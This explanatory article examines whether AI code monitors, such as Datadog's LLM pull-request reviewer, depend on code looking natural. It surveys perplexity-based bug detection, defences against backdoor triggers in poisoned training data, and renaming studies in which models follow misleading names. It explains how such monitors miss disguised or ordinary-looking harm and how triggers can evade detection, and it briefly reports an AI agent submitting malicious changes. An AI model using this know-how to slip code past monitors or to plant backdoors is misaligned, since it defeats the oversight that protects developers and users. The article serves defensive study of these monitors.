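# Do AI code monitors depend on code looking natural?

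## Code monitors and the regularity of ordinary code

A code monitor is a model or program that reads code and judges whether it is harmful or flawed. Some monitors follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as a list of dangerous function calls. Others are learned, meaning that their developers trained them on examples instead of writing down the criteria. Companies use monitors to look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone intended them. Monitors also look for deliberate harm, such as a backdoor (code placed to give hidden access or trigger hidden behaviour) or sabotage (changes that make a program fail or mislead while appearing to be honest work). AI systems write a growing share of new code, faster than people can review it, and they now do much of the reviewing too.

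Learned monitors are trained largely on ordinary code, which is repetitive. They might therefore give different verdicts on two programs that do exactly the same thing if one is written in an unfamiliar style. Experiments would have to measure how often this happens and which kinds of mistakes result.

### A monitor in daily use

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, runs a learned monitor on its own code. Its programmers propose changes as pull requests, which are sets of edits that colleagues can review before they join the main program. In *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues report nearly 10,000 pull requests a week. For each one, Datadog's system, BewAIre, extracts the changed lines, adds information about the author and the repository, and sends everything to a large language model, which labels the change benign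 or malicious and writes a reason. If a change is too long for the model to handle well, the system splits it into chunks and labels the whole change malicious if any chunk is labeled malicious.

A monitor's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it passes. Datadog's early prototypes had a false positive rate of over 10%. With 10,000 changes a week, almost all of them harmless, that comes to about a thousand false alarms, and no security team would keep reading them. Over six months, Datadog cut the rate to 0.03%, or about three false alarms a week, by rewriting the model's instructions, excluding patterns known to be safe and collecting labelled examples.

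The false negative rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed. On a test set of several hundred changes, Lamb and colleagues reported accuracy above 99.3% but a balanced accuracy of only "above 93.5%". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed, so the rarity of attacks doesn't inflate it. If the monitor passed nearly every harmless change, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% would mean that it caught about 87% of the malicious ones. The monitor did catch every malicious change in a separate collection of known attacks on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages.

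By June 2026 Datadog had added a second stage. A cheap model now screens every change, and a stronger one investigates whatever the first flags, looking up the author's history, earlier edits and the outside packages that the change brings in. In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues tested this setup on 690 changes. Accuracy rose from 97.4% (18 errors) to 99.86% (one error). False positives fell from 17 to 0, but there was one missed attack both before and after. The second model sees only the changes that the first flags, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first missed. The team therefore tuned the first model to flag changes more readily. Together, the two stages detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages.

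The system is also fast. On 27 February 2026, an AI agent opened a malicious change in one of Datadog's public repositories, and the alert arrived 33 seconds later, according to the timeline in *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper). A second attempt 18 minutes later also triggered an alert, but the alert did not stop it from running a command in the company's build system, where other restrictions contained it.

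Many monitors produce a score instead of a label, and their users choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more harmful code but also flags more harmless code. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUROC, which is the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful item above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. For example, if two harmful changes score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless change. The harmful change scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC does not account for how rare harm is, so a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

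BewAIre's explanations give some idea of what it counts as evidence, although a language model's explanation may not match what actually produced its verdict. In 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions, a widely used tool for automating software builds. BewAIre's verdict on that change began with what the code did, which was to steal secrets from the machines it ran on. It then listed further red flags, including a misleading description and obfuscation, which means making code hard to understand without changing what it does. Datadog's customer version of the monitor also checks for obfuscated code, according to Qian, Blazquez and Hamsen in *Detect source code attacks with Datadog Code Threat Detection*. So a working monitor does treat odd appearance as a sign of malice, and whether that is wise depends on how regular honest code is.

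### The naturalness hypothesis

Programmers use only a few of the many ways a programming language lets them write the same thing. In *On the Naturalness of Software*, Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012) hypothesized that "the programs that real people actually write are mostly simple and rather repetitive", and so a statistical language model should predict them well. In this sense, code is natural to the degree that a language model trained on ordinary code can predict it.

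Their models were very simple n-gram models, which treat code as a sequence of tokens (names, numbers, keywords, brackets) and predict each token from the few before it. To estimate the chance that a token follows three others, the model counts how often that sequence of four occurred in the training code and divides by how often the first three occurred. A programmer who has typed the start of a loop, `for(i=0;i<10`, will nearly always continue with `;i++)`, so the model gives those tokens high probabilities.

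The measure of success is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token. For a program *s* made of *n* tokens *a*₁ to *a*ₙ,

H(s) = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(aᵢ | a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of those before it. A token with probability 1/2 carries one bit of surprise, a token with probability 1/4 carries two, and each further halving adds another. Perplexity is two raised to the cross-entropy. It gives the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as uncertain.

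A four-token fragment is enough to show the arithmetic. In the second version, the programmer has replaced the first token, a common name, with a rare one.

| Token | Probability, common name | Surprise | Probability, rare name | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 1/8 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 3 bits |
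| Total | | 7 bits | | 16 bits |
| Cross-entropy | | 1.75 bits | | 4 bits |
| Perplexity | | about 3.4 | | 16 |

The perplexity has more than quadrupled, and the program does the same thing as before. (In a real model the rare name would also disturb the predictions for the tokens after it. The table holds those fixed.)

Hindle and colleagues measured how predictable ten Java projects and two standard collections of English were, training a model on 90% of each and testing it on the rest. English started at about 10 bits per word with no context and levelled off just under 8 as context was added. Java fell much further, in some cases below 2 bits. A drop from 8 bits to 2 narrows the choice from some 250 equally likely words to four.

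"On the Naturalness of Software" reports a test of whether Java's rigid grammar might explain all of this regularity, in which a model was trained on one project and tested on the other nine. Each project was more predictable to a model trained on its own code than to a model trained on any other project. The regularity came partly from each team's own vocabulary and habits, so code from an unfamiliar project will look surprising to a monitor even when nothing is wrong with it.

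### How much of the regularity is grammar

The test across projects did not settle the matter, because every project was in Java and shared its punctuation. *Analyzing the Predictability of Source Code* (Rahman, 2018) tested the effect of fixed syntax directly by deleting it. In 134 open-source projects, keywords, operators and separators such as brackets and semicolons made up 59% of all Java tokens. The share ranged from 41% in Ruby to 61% in C#. Deleting these tokens roughly doubled the cross-entropy of Java for all but the shortest sequences. English required about 2.9 times as many bits per token as Java before the deletion and about 1.5 times as many after it. The gap shrank to between 10% and 20% when the English came from posts about programming on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow.

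Punctuation accounted for much of code's predictability, but not all of it. Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu, in *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, also removed the fixed vocabulary, and in a separate experiment compared Java and English as parse trees, which show grammatical structure. Java was more repetitive than English both times. They concluded that some of the repetition must come from human choice, perhaps because code is laborious to read and familiar forms save effort. Legal texts, technical texts and English written by second-language learners showed similar repetition, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. *Bringing Structure to Naturalness* (Pârtachi and Sugiyama, 2025) starts from the same premise, that code is predictable and syntax accounts for much of that predictability.

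The distinction matters here because an edit can disturb one source of regularity and leave the other intact. Renaming a variable changes a name that someone chose but leaves every bracket and keyword in place. Rahman also found regularity deeper than the wording: calls to Java's standard library were more predictable than the rest of the code once syntax was excluded, and graphs of how data and control pass between operations were more repetitive than token sequences of the same size. A monitor that relied on such patterns could still use them after the names changed.

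Large language models have replaced n-grams, and the regularities are still there. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) used 18 models to compute perplexity on 2,254 files in 14 languages. Raw perplexities are not comparable between models, so they compared rankings. Java, Go, C# and PHP were the most predictable languages, while Shell, used for command-line scripts, was the least predictable for all 18 models. A monitor with a single perplexity threshold would treat a benign Shell script as more suspicious than a benign Java class purely because of the language.

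AI systems seem to write code with a more predictable structure than human code. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from the same descriptions. The raw text showed no consistent pattern, and ChatGPT's Python was slightly less predictable than the human code (5.26 bits against 5.06). With all names and literal values masked, human code was the least predictable in all three languages. In Python it measured roughly 0.95 bits per token, against 0.75 to 0.82 for the AI models. Those models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the exact gap may have changed. Improta and colleagues point out that existing review tools and habits developed around human code. If a monitor treats predictable structure as a sign of safety, it will tend to rate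 code from other AI systems as less suspicious, and that is the code companies most need it to check.

### Why monitors cannot avoid relying on cues

It would be simpler to ignore a program's appearance and work out what it does, but this is possible only for some programs and some questions. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if the answer to a question about a program's behaviour is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer it correctly for every program. This result is known as Rice's theorem.

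Suppose a monitor could always tell whether a program will ever send out a password. For any program A, we could build a new one that first simulates A, with no outside effects, and then sends out a password. The new program sends the password only if A finishes. The monitor's answer would therefore reveal whether A finishes, but Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

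The theorem rules out a monitor that gives a correct verdict on every program. A tool can still be right about most programs, or err only in one direction by rejecting whatever it cannot prove safe. In practice, a monitor must judge partly from cues such as names, comments, familiar patterns and knowledge of the author. It is an open question how badly it fails when those cues don't match what the code does.

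### Three kinds of dependence and two tests

A monitor might miss harmful code (a false negative) when familiar cues are gone. If it learned to recognise password theft partly by the names programmers usually give to passwords, it can miss the same theft when those names are changed.

A monitor might also wrongly flag honest programmers' code because it is odd. Odd code does warrant some suspicion, since buggy code is on average less predictable, as Kotti and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work. But harmless code can be odd for many reasons, including an unusual language, a team's own conventions, or obfuscation to protect a company's product from copying.

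Finally, a monitor might pass harmful code because the code looks ordinary, even if nobody disguised it. For example, a vulnerability can consist of one missing check in an otherwise conventional function. This is again a false negative, but a developer can't prevent it by making the monitor flag unusual code more readily. That change might well catch a program whose names somebody had scrambled, but it would also produce more false alarms.

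Two tests can expose these faults. Risse and Böhme (2023), in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, define both tests using the true answer, g(c), which is 1 if a piece of code c contains a vulnerability and 0 if it does not. The first applies a change t that preserves behaviour, such as renaming, so that g(t(c)) = g(c) and a correct verdict should stay the same. This test reveals whether a monitor relies on cues that the change removes, or flags code because it looks unusual. The second makes a small edit that adds or removes a vulnerability, so that g(t(c)) ≠ g(c) and a correct verdict should flip, even though the code looks almost the same. This test reveals whether a monitor accepts code because it looks ordinary.

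A monitor needs to detect harmful code as well as give the same verdict after a renaming. One that called everything harmless would pass the renaming test but be useless. However, a monitor that flags code more often once it is obfuscated is not necessarily making a mistake, because names and comments are real evidence of what a programmer meant, and attackers have more reason than most people to hide their intentions. The false positive rate shows how often the monitor flags harmless code.

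A failed test does not always indicate a preference for natural code. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to judge whether solutions to programming exercises were correct, then changed only the surface of the code. A comment that misdescribed the task cut GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions from 86.5% to 59.8%. Random variable names make code less natural, but they made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more lenient. It accepted more of the correct Python solutions (73.0%, up from 64.2%) and rejected fewer of the wrong ones (69.0%, down from 80.7%). These models are several generations old and were judging correctness, not malice, but their verdicts plainly depended on the code's form.

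## Surprise as a detector of bugs and poisoned training code

If ordinary code is predictable, one way to look for bad code is to look for unpredictable code. Several research teams have built detectors that use a language model to score each token, line or file by its cross-entropy and flag the highest scorers. These detectors use little other evidence, so their results show fairly directly how much surprise reveals about a program.

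### Buggy lines before and after the fix

Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2016), in *On the “Naturalness” of Buggy Code*, tested whether faulty lines are less natural than other lines. They studied ten open-source Java projects, including the search engine Elasticsearch and the database Derby, each during the year when it had the most bug fixes. They found 7,139 bug-fix commits (a commit is a recorded set of edits). Their 2015 preprint covers longer periods in the same projects and counts 8,296. The figures below come from the 2016 version.

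The team identified fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "bug", "error" and "fix". In a manual check of 300 commits, the search had classified 96% correctly. The team labeled every line a fix deleted or changed as buggy, and every line it added as fixed.

Their language model was an n-gram model trained on all the other files in the project. It also had a cache of the token sequences in the file under test, which made names that recurred in that file less surprising. The model predicted each token from the tokens before it and again from those after it. A line's entropy was the average entropy of its tokens.

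Buggy lines averaged 6.21 bits and other lines 5.34. That difference is small compared with how much lines vary. Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.26. If both groups of scores followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.57, slightly better than guessing.

| Lines deleted by the fix | Share of all fixes | Buggy lines above other lines | Cohen's *d* | Drop after the fix | Cohen's *d* |
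|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.95–2.00 bits | 0.61 | 1.58–1.67 bits | 0.60 |
| Up to 4 | 35% | 1.37–1.40 bits | 0.43 | 1.16–1.23 bits | 0.41 |
| Up to 15 | 56% | 0.91–0.93 bits | 0.29 | 0.75–0.81 bits | 0.26 |
| Any number | 100% | 0.86–0.87 bits | 0.26 | 0.69–0.74 bits | 0.19 |

The differences were largest for the smallest fixes. Ray and colleagues attribute this to tangled commits, in which a programmer combines a bug fix with unrelated edits. Their method counts every deleted line as buggy, so a large commit mixes ordinary lines in with the faulty ones.

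Surprise worked well on one bug in Netty, a networking library. A programmer had called a method named `setSuccess` where the rest of the file used `trySuccess`. The faulty line scored 5.96 bits of surprise and the corrected line 1.34. For another Netty bug, the fix was more surprising than the faulty line. A programmer had copied an error message and forgotten to change the variable `maxChunkSize` to `maxHeaderSize`. The faulty line scored only 2.70 bits because the same text already existed in the project, while the corrected line scored 8.45. A harmless new logging statement in Facebook's Android toolkit scored 9.89, higher than either bug.

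The longest-lived bugs were the least surprising. Fixing a bug within nine months of its introduction lowered the code's entropy by about 2.7 bits. Fixing bugs that had lasted between nine months and two years lowered it by less than 0.2 bits, and fixing older ones did not always lower it. Ray and colleagues suggest that surprising bugs may be easier to find, or may cause failures that users run into sooner. Either way, an entropy detector works best on the bugs that people already fix quickly.

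### Reading the most surprising lines first

Reviewers rarely have time to read a whole project, so it matters which lines a detector lists first. Ray and colleagues ranked lines from most to least suspicious and plotted the share of bugs found against the share of lines read. They measured the area under this curve up to a limit, such as 5% of the lines. Reading lines in random order finds 5% of the bugs in 5% of the lines, which gives a triangle with an area of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00125.

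At the 5% limit, raw entropy clearly beat random order in only three of the ten projects, because entropy also depends on the type of line. A line that declares a new class or method contains a new name, so it scores high whether or not it is faulty. Loops score low because programmers write them in much the same way every time, yet they contain more bugs than lines that import other code.

The team therefore compared each line with others of its kind by subtracting the average entropy for that kind from the line's own and dividing by the standard deviation. They then weighted the result according to how often such lines had been buggy in the past. With both adjustments, and counting only small fixes, the area at the 5% limit was 93% larger than for random order. Some of that gain came from the record of past bugs rather than from surprise.

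Ray and colleagues compared the adjusted entropy ranking with PMD and FindBugs, two popular static checkers, which search for known types of mistake without running the program. On bugs that users reported after release in five of the projects, the ranking did about as well as either tool. It also improved both tools when the team used it to order warnings that the checker had given the same priority. A checker's warning names a suspected fault, whereas a high entropy score does not indicate what might be wrong. The team did not test whether the ranking helped programmers find bugs in practice.

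### Do bugs cause the surprise?

The fall in entropy after a fix may not mean that the bug itself made the line unnatural. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Relationship between Defects and Source Code's Unnaturalness*, checked this on bug collections that leave out the unrelated edits in each fix. Buggy lines were again less natural than others across programming languages, but the fixed lines were, on average, just as unnatural as the buggy ones.

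If tangled commits had diluted the effect, cleaner data should have shown a larger drop after the fix, but Jiang and colleagues found no significant drop. The two studies used different bugs, so the newer one does not show that the earlier measurements were wrong. It does suggest another explanation for them, that bugs tend to occur in code that is unusual for some other reason and stays unusual after the fix. Consistent with this, when Jiang and colleagues inserted artificial bugs with a standard tool-based method, the affected lines did not become significantly less natural.

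The one exception was bugs that involved checking, where fixes did make the code more natural. In an example Ray and colleagues give from the search library Lucene, a programmer created a directory without checking that the operation had succeeded. That line scored 9.21 bits, and adding the usual check lowered the score to 5.34. Missing checks cause many vulnerabilities, so surprise may be more useful for detecting some security flaws than its average performance suggests.

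However, naturalness did very badly as a detector on its own. Jiang and colleagues report a precision of less than 1%, meaning fewer than one in a hundred flagged lines was buggy. A ranking can beat random order and still have such low precision. If one line in a thousand is buggy and a ranking triples that rate among the lines it flags, a reviewer will still read more than 300 harmless lines for each bug.

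Entropy has been more useful when other tools have already narrowed the search. *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair* (2024) used entropy from three large language models to reorder the first six locations that bug-finding tools had proposed, and the true location moved up the list. In the same study, ranking candidate repairs by how much each changed the code's entropy saved TBar, an automatic repair tool, an average of 24 test runs per bug.

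### Finding poisoned training code

Researchers have also used surprise to find tampered training data. Developers train code models on large collections of public code. Anyone can publish code, so an attacker can add samples that pair a trigger with an answer the attacker chose. The trigger might be a rare word inside a variable name, or dead code (code that never has any effect). A model trained on these samples behaves normally until its input contains the trigger.

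The poisoned model can itself be a monitor. In *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small code model to find defects in C functions, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. The model then labelled 99% of functions containing the trigger as free of defects.

Their defence, KillBadCode, cleans the data before training begins. It assumes that a trigger makes code less natural, and works in four steps:

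1. Train a 4-gram model on a small set of clean code. About 2,000 snippets were enough.
2. Measure the cross-entropy of each sample in the suspect data, then delete one token at a time and measure again. If deleting a token makes the sample more predictable, record the size of the drop.
3. For each distinct token, add up the drops over all the samples.
4. Treat the ten tokens with the largest totals as triggers, and remove every sample that contains any of them.

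KillBadCode differs from earlier work in its third step. ONION, a defence designed for English text, judges each sample separately and flags any word whose removal lowers the perplexity. Clean code contains many such tokens. In one C function, the trigger was a whole line of dead code. Deleting ordinary tokens such as `static` and `uint8_t` made the function more predictable, but deleting any single token of the trigger made it less predictable, because the rest of the line then looked even stranger.

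Sun and colleagues ran ONION on the poisoned C functions, using perplexities from a large code model. ONION flagged 69% of the clean samples but only 25% of the poisoned ones, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 69% of all samples at random.

Adding up the drops across samples works because an attacker has to repeat the trigger. Suppose deleting the trigger `rb` from one sample lowers the cross-entropy by 0.2 bits, while deleting `hex`, a harmless but unusual word, lowers it by 0.5. On that sample alone, `hex` looks more suspicious. But if deleting `rb` causes the same drop in 200 poisoned samples, and deleting `hex` does so in only ten, the totals are 40 bits for `rb` and 5 for `hex`.

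Sun and colleagues tested KillBadCode in 20 scenarios, combining five ways of poisoning data with four tasks: finding defects in C, recognising Java functions that do the same thing, searching Python code and repairing Java bugs. It caught every poisoned sample in every scenario, a recall of 100%. They report an average false positive rate of 8.30%, although their figures for the individual scenarios average about 7%. The rate ranged from 0.5% to 23% and was highest when the attacker renamed variables.

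A false positive rate of 8% does little harm when cleaning training data. The developer loses some good samples, but the models that Sun and colleagues trained on the remaining data performed about as well as before. Cleaning the data reduced the share of C functions with the trigger that the model labelled free of defects from 99% to 34%. A model trained on clean data still labelled 31% of them that way, because it was a weak detector. In a review system like Datadog's, a false positive rate of 8% would mean about 830 false alarms a week.

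### A better language model made a worse detector

Sun and colleagues repeated one of the tests on the C functions with two stronger neural language models, CodeBERT and the much larger CodeLlama, in place of the 4-gram model.

| Language model | False positive rate | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 3.81% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6.5 hours |
| CodeLlama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 hours |

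CodeLlama caught every poisoned sample only because it flagged almost everything. The 4-gram model scored the trigger `rb` more than ten times higher than the next token on the list, while CodeBERT scored it about the same as ordinary tokens. This is probably because a 4-gram model uses only the three previous tokens, so an unfamiliar token badly disrupts its predictions, whereas a neural model can recover by using the whole function as context. Present-day monitors are large language models, so a trigger that stands out in a simple statistical model's scores may have little effect on their perplexity.

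KillBadCode also depends on how it divides code into tokens. When Sun and colleagues switched to CodeBERT's tokenizer, average recall on the C functions dropped from 100% to 8%. That tokenizer tends to keep longer pieces of code together, so a trigger inside one never gets its own total. The method also ignores comments, where an attacker could place a trigger.

KillBadCode held up better against attackers who knew how it worked. Sun and colleagues tried two attacks designed to make triggers look natural, and it still caught about 96% and 95% of the poisoned samples on average. Very common words look natural but make poor triggers, because they appear in the training data alongside every kind of answer, so the model does not learn to connect them with the answer the attacker wants.

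### Judging one sample at a time

A monitor that reviews a single change has to decide from one piece of code, as ONION does, and cannot combine evidence from hundreds of poisoned samples. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how well perplexity works under that restriction in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*. They inserted dead code into 5% of the samples in collections of short Python programs and tried to pick out the altered ones.

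ONION had an AUROC of 0.50 or 0.51 with a small code model and at most 0.61 with CodeLlama. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was very low, averaging between 0.09 and 0.14. For comparison, if 5% of samples are poisoned, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.05 × 1 / 1.05, or about 0.095.

Tsai and colleagues got better results by deleting whole lines instead of single tokens. Their method, DePA, scores each line by how predictable the program is without it, and flags lines that score more than 1.5 standard deviations above that program's average. Deleting a full line removes all of a one-line trigger, and comparing lines within a program accounts for programs that are odd throughout.

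DePA raised the AUROC to 0.80, but its average F1 was only 0.28. At that F1, if DePA had caught every poisoned sample, about five in six of its flags would have been false. It was much better at locating the dead code in samples known to contain some, with an accuracy of 0.85. When Tsai and colleagues used an automated search to find dead code that would evade the detector, its F1 dropped to 0.19. They also tested two ordinary static checkers for Python, Vulture and Pylint, and neither recognised any of the dead code.

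Other attacks on training data leave even less for a filter to find. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) found that most of the defences it tested gave little protection.

### Confusing spots and whole snippets

Surprise might also help a monitor by pointing to code that human reviewers are likely to misread. Researchers call small patterns that are valid but misleading "atoms of confusion". For example, `R = 3 + V1++` sets `R` to 3 plus the old value of `V1`, then increases `V1` by one. Increasing `V1` in a separate statement afterward has the same effect and is easier to follow.

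Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, compared 72 pairs of Java snippets, each with a confusing version and a clear one. They measured perplexity with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open code model. Their human data came from an earlier experiment that recorded the eye movements and electrical brain activity of 24 people as they read the snippets. When people read text that is unexpected but plausible, their brains show a response that peaks about 0.6 seconds after their eyes land on it.

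In one pair, the highest perplexity of any token at the confusing spot was 555, or about nine bits of surprise. At the same spot in the clear version it was 1, or no surprise. The perplexity of the whole snippet differed much less, at 26 against 20. The most surprising token in the snippet was elsewhere and scored 2,661 in both versions.

Among the confusing versions, spots with higher perplexity also tended to produce stronger brain responses. The rank correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.05 among the clear versions, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means both measures put the spots in the same order. Abdelsalam and colleagues then used peaks in perplexity to search for confusing code automatically. The search found 64% of the known confusing patterns, but it marked nearly as many regions in the clear versions (112) as in the confusing ones (115). Some of those extra regions may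 also have been hard to read, since perplexity and brain response were correlated there too (0.31).

Code that confuses people is not necessarily faulty. *Reevaluating the Defect Proneness of Atoms of Confusion in Java Systems* examined 76,610 pull requests from six projects and found no relation between confusing code patterns and bug fixes. A perplexity peak may therefore show a reviewer where to read slowly without being evidence of a bug.

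Monitors usually have to judge a whole function or change, so they would need to combine many token scores into one. Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues (2026) tried simple ways of doing this in *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* They compared the perplexity of 50 Java methods with the methods' difficulty, based on answers that 63 developers and students had given to questions about them. The correlation was 0.18, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few methods. Using each method's highest token score instead gave 0.23, which was also too weak. They also tested 171 changes that programmers had accepted because they made code easier to understand. The older version had the higher perplexity only 47% of the time.

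Part of the problem is that averaging hides a single surprising token. In a method of 200 tokens that average one bit each, a nine-bit spike at a confusing spot raises the average to just 1.04 bits. Using the highest score instead avoids this, but that score often belongs to a rare name, an unusual number or a token near the start, where the model has little context. Longer methods are also more likely to contain such a token. Rong and colleagues tried capping the extreme values, but capping doesn't separate confusing expressions from unfamiliar names.

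People also disagreed about which methods were difficult. For half of the 50 methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct, so the answers didn't clearly show whether those methods were easy or hard. Excluding them did not produce a reliable correlation with perplexity either.

The choice of language model also mattered. With one DeepSeek model, methods with a higher median perplexity tended to be slightly harder for people (a correlation of 0.25). On a second set of tasks, in which students predicted a program's output, the same model gave a correlation of −0.64, so the more surprising programs tended to be easier. That set had only 12 programs after filtering, so the exact figure may not mean much. But none of the models Rong and colleagues tried gave a consistently positive correlation on both sets, and the highest token scores for the same code varied widely between models.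 A developer who sets an alarm threshold using one model's perplexity would need a new one after switching models.

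## What models understand when names are removed or wrong

Renaming is the simplest way to test whether a model relies on familiar wording, because names mean nothing to a computer, apart from rare cases such as code that looks up its own names while running. Here is a short Python function with bad names:

```python
def compute_max(values):
    largest = 0
    for v in values:
        largest = largest + v
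    return largest
```

For the list 3, 5, 2, the variable `largest` starts at 0, becomes 3, then 8, then 10, and the function returns 10. The function adds up the list, although its names suggest that it finds the largest number, which would be 5. If the names were `method1` and `var1`, a reader would have to follow the arithmetic to learn what the function does. A monitor that copes with missing names may still fail on misleading ones, because they add a false clue, so the two need separate tests.

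### Summaries and predicted outputs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Coder 480B with both kinds of renaming. One task was to summarise the purpose of a piece of Python code. GPT-4o graded each summary against a reference, and the team converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

Some of the code came from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes (a class groups data with the functions that work on it). One class implements Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how a player wins. After the renaming, it described grid updates and neighbour counts line by line but never mentioned what they were for. Across the benchmark, GPT-4o's average score for classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3's score fell the least, from 87.7 to 76.7.

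Renaming had little effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, where GPT-4o's score fell from 73.4 to 70.1. Variable names in those solutions are typically about two characters long, compared with eight in ClassEval, so renaming removed little information. Models can also often infer the task from the algorithm itself.

A person might also fail to recognise Minesweeper from grid arithmetic alone, so a worse summary is not clearly a fault. Predicting a program's output is a stricter test, because the output depends only on the operations. Le and colleagues tested the models this way on 37 complex classes and 96 complex contest solutions, using four renaming schemes. The table gives the four models' average accuracy on a single attempt.

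| Names | Example | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Numbered placeholders | `var1` | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | long runs of one character | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Words from another field | `glucagon_d6` | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a sum | 81.1% | 87.2% |

All four schemes lowered the average score, so names affected answers that shouldn't depend on them. The look-alike strings lowered it more than the misleading names did, probably in part because the models mixed up variables that were hard to tell apart, and not only because the names had lost their meaning. The numbered placeholders avoid this problem, and they lowered scores by about 4 points on the classes and 7 on the contest solutions.

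Memorized answers explain some of the remaining loss in accuracy. The team wrote new inputs for the same programs and counted how often a model gave the benchmark's published output instead of the correct new one. On the contest problems, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, five times with look-alike strings and twice with misleading names. Familiar names apparently helped it recall answers from its training data, so its score on the original code overstated how well it could follow a program. DeepSeek V3 never repeated an old answer on these problems, and numbered placeholders lowered its accuracy by less than one point.

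### Missing and misleading names compared

In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of renaming more directly. They replaced a function's names either with placeholders or with names borrowed from an unrelated function. The model was then given descriptions of both functions and chose which one matched the code, so guessing would be right half the time.

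| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

Three of the four models did almost as well without meaningful names as with them, but lost 20 to 25 points when the names were wrong. They could evidently work out the right answer from the code, but often followed the names when these contradicted it. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be different in newer models.

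Without names, GPT-4o mini could still choose the better of two descriptions, but it was less likely to accept a correct description shown alone. When it judged whether a single description matched the code, it accepted 77% of true descriptions with the original names, 59% with placeholders and 39% with borrowed names. It rejected nearly all false descriptions in all three conditions.

Shen and colleagues also looked for a task where names would hardly matter. They selected 317 Python variables whose type (whole number, text, list and so on) was clear from the surrounding lines, and changed only each variable's name. Accuracy at identifying the type changed by at most about 3 points, and none of the differences from the original code was statistically significant. Names did affect the output predictions that Le and colleagues measured, possibly because predicting an output can require tracing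 a long program, while a type is often clear from a line or two.

Judging whether code is malicious is usually more like the harder tasks. A function that copies files to a remote server could be backing them up or stealing them, and the operations might be identical. Names can help tell the two apart, but an attacker can choose misleading ones.

### Names that cause false matches

Ordinary programmers also write misleading names accidentally, so removing names can help a model understand the code. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (Neumüller, Boll and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell if methods from open-source Java projects implemented particular algorithms, such as binary search or bubble sort, first with the original names and then with random ones. The table shows precision (how many reported matches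 were real) and recall (how many real implementations the model found).

| Model | Precision, original names | Precision, random names | Recall, original names | Recall, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 65% | 92% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59% | 76% | 90% | 85% |

Random names lowered recall by 4 to 5 points for two of the three models. Neumüller and colleagues describe a similar fall for all three, but in their figures Llama's recall rises. Precision rose by 5 to 17 points for every model.

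If 100 methods implement an algorithm, Mixtral, at its average rates, would find 90 of them with the original names and report about 63 false matches. With random names, it would find 85 and report about 27 false matches. Neumüller and colleagues suggest that a generic name such as `sort` had led models to report bubble sort in methods that did something else.

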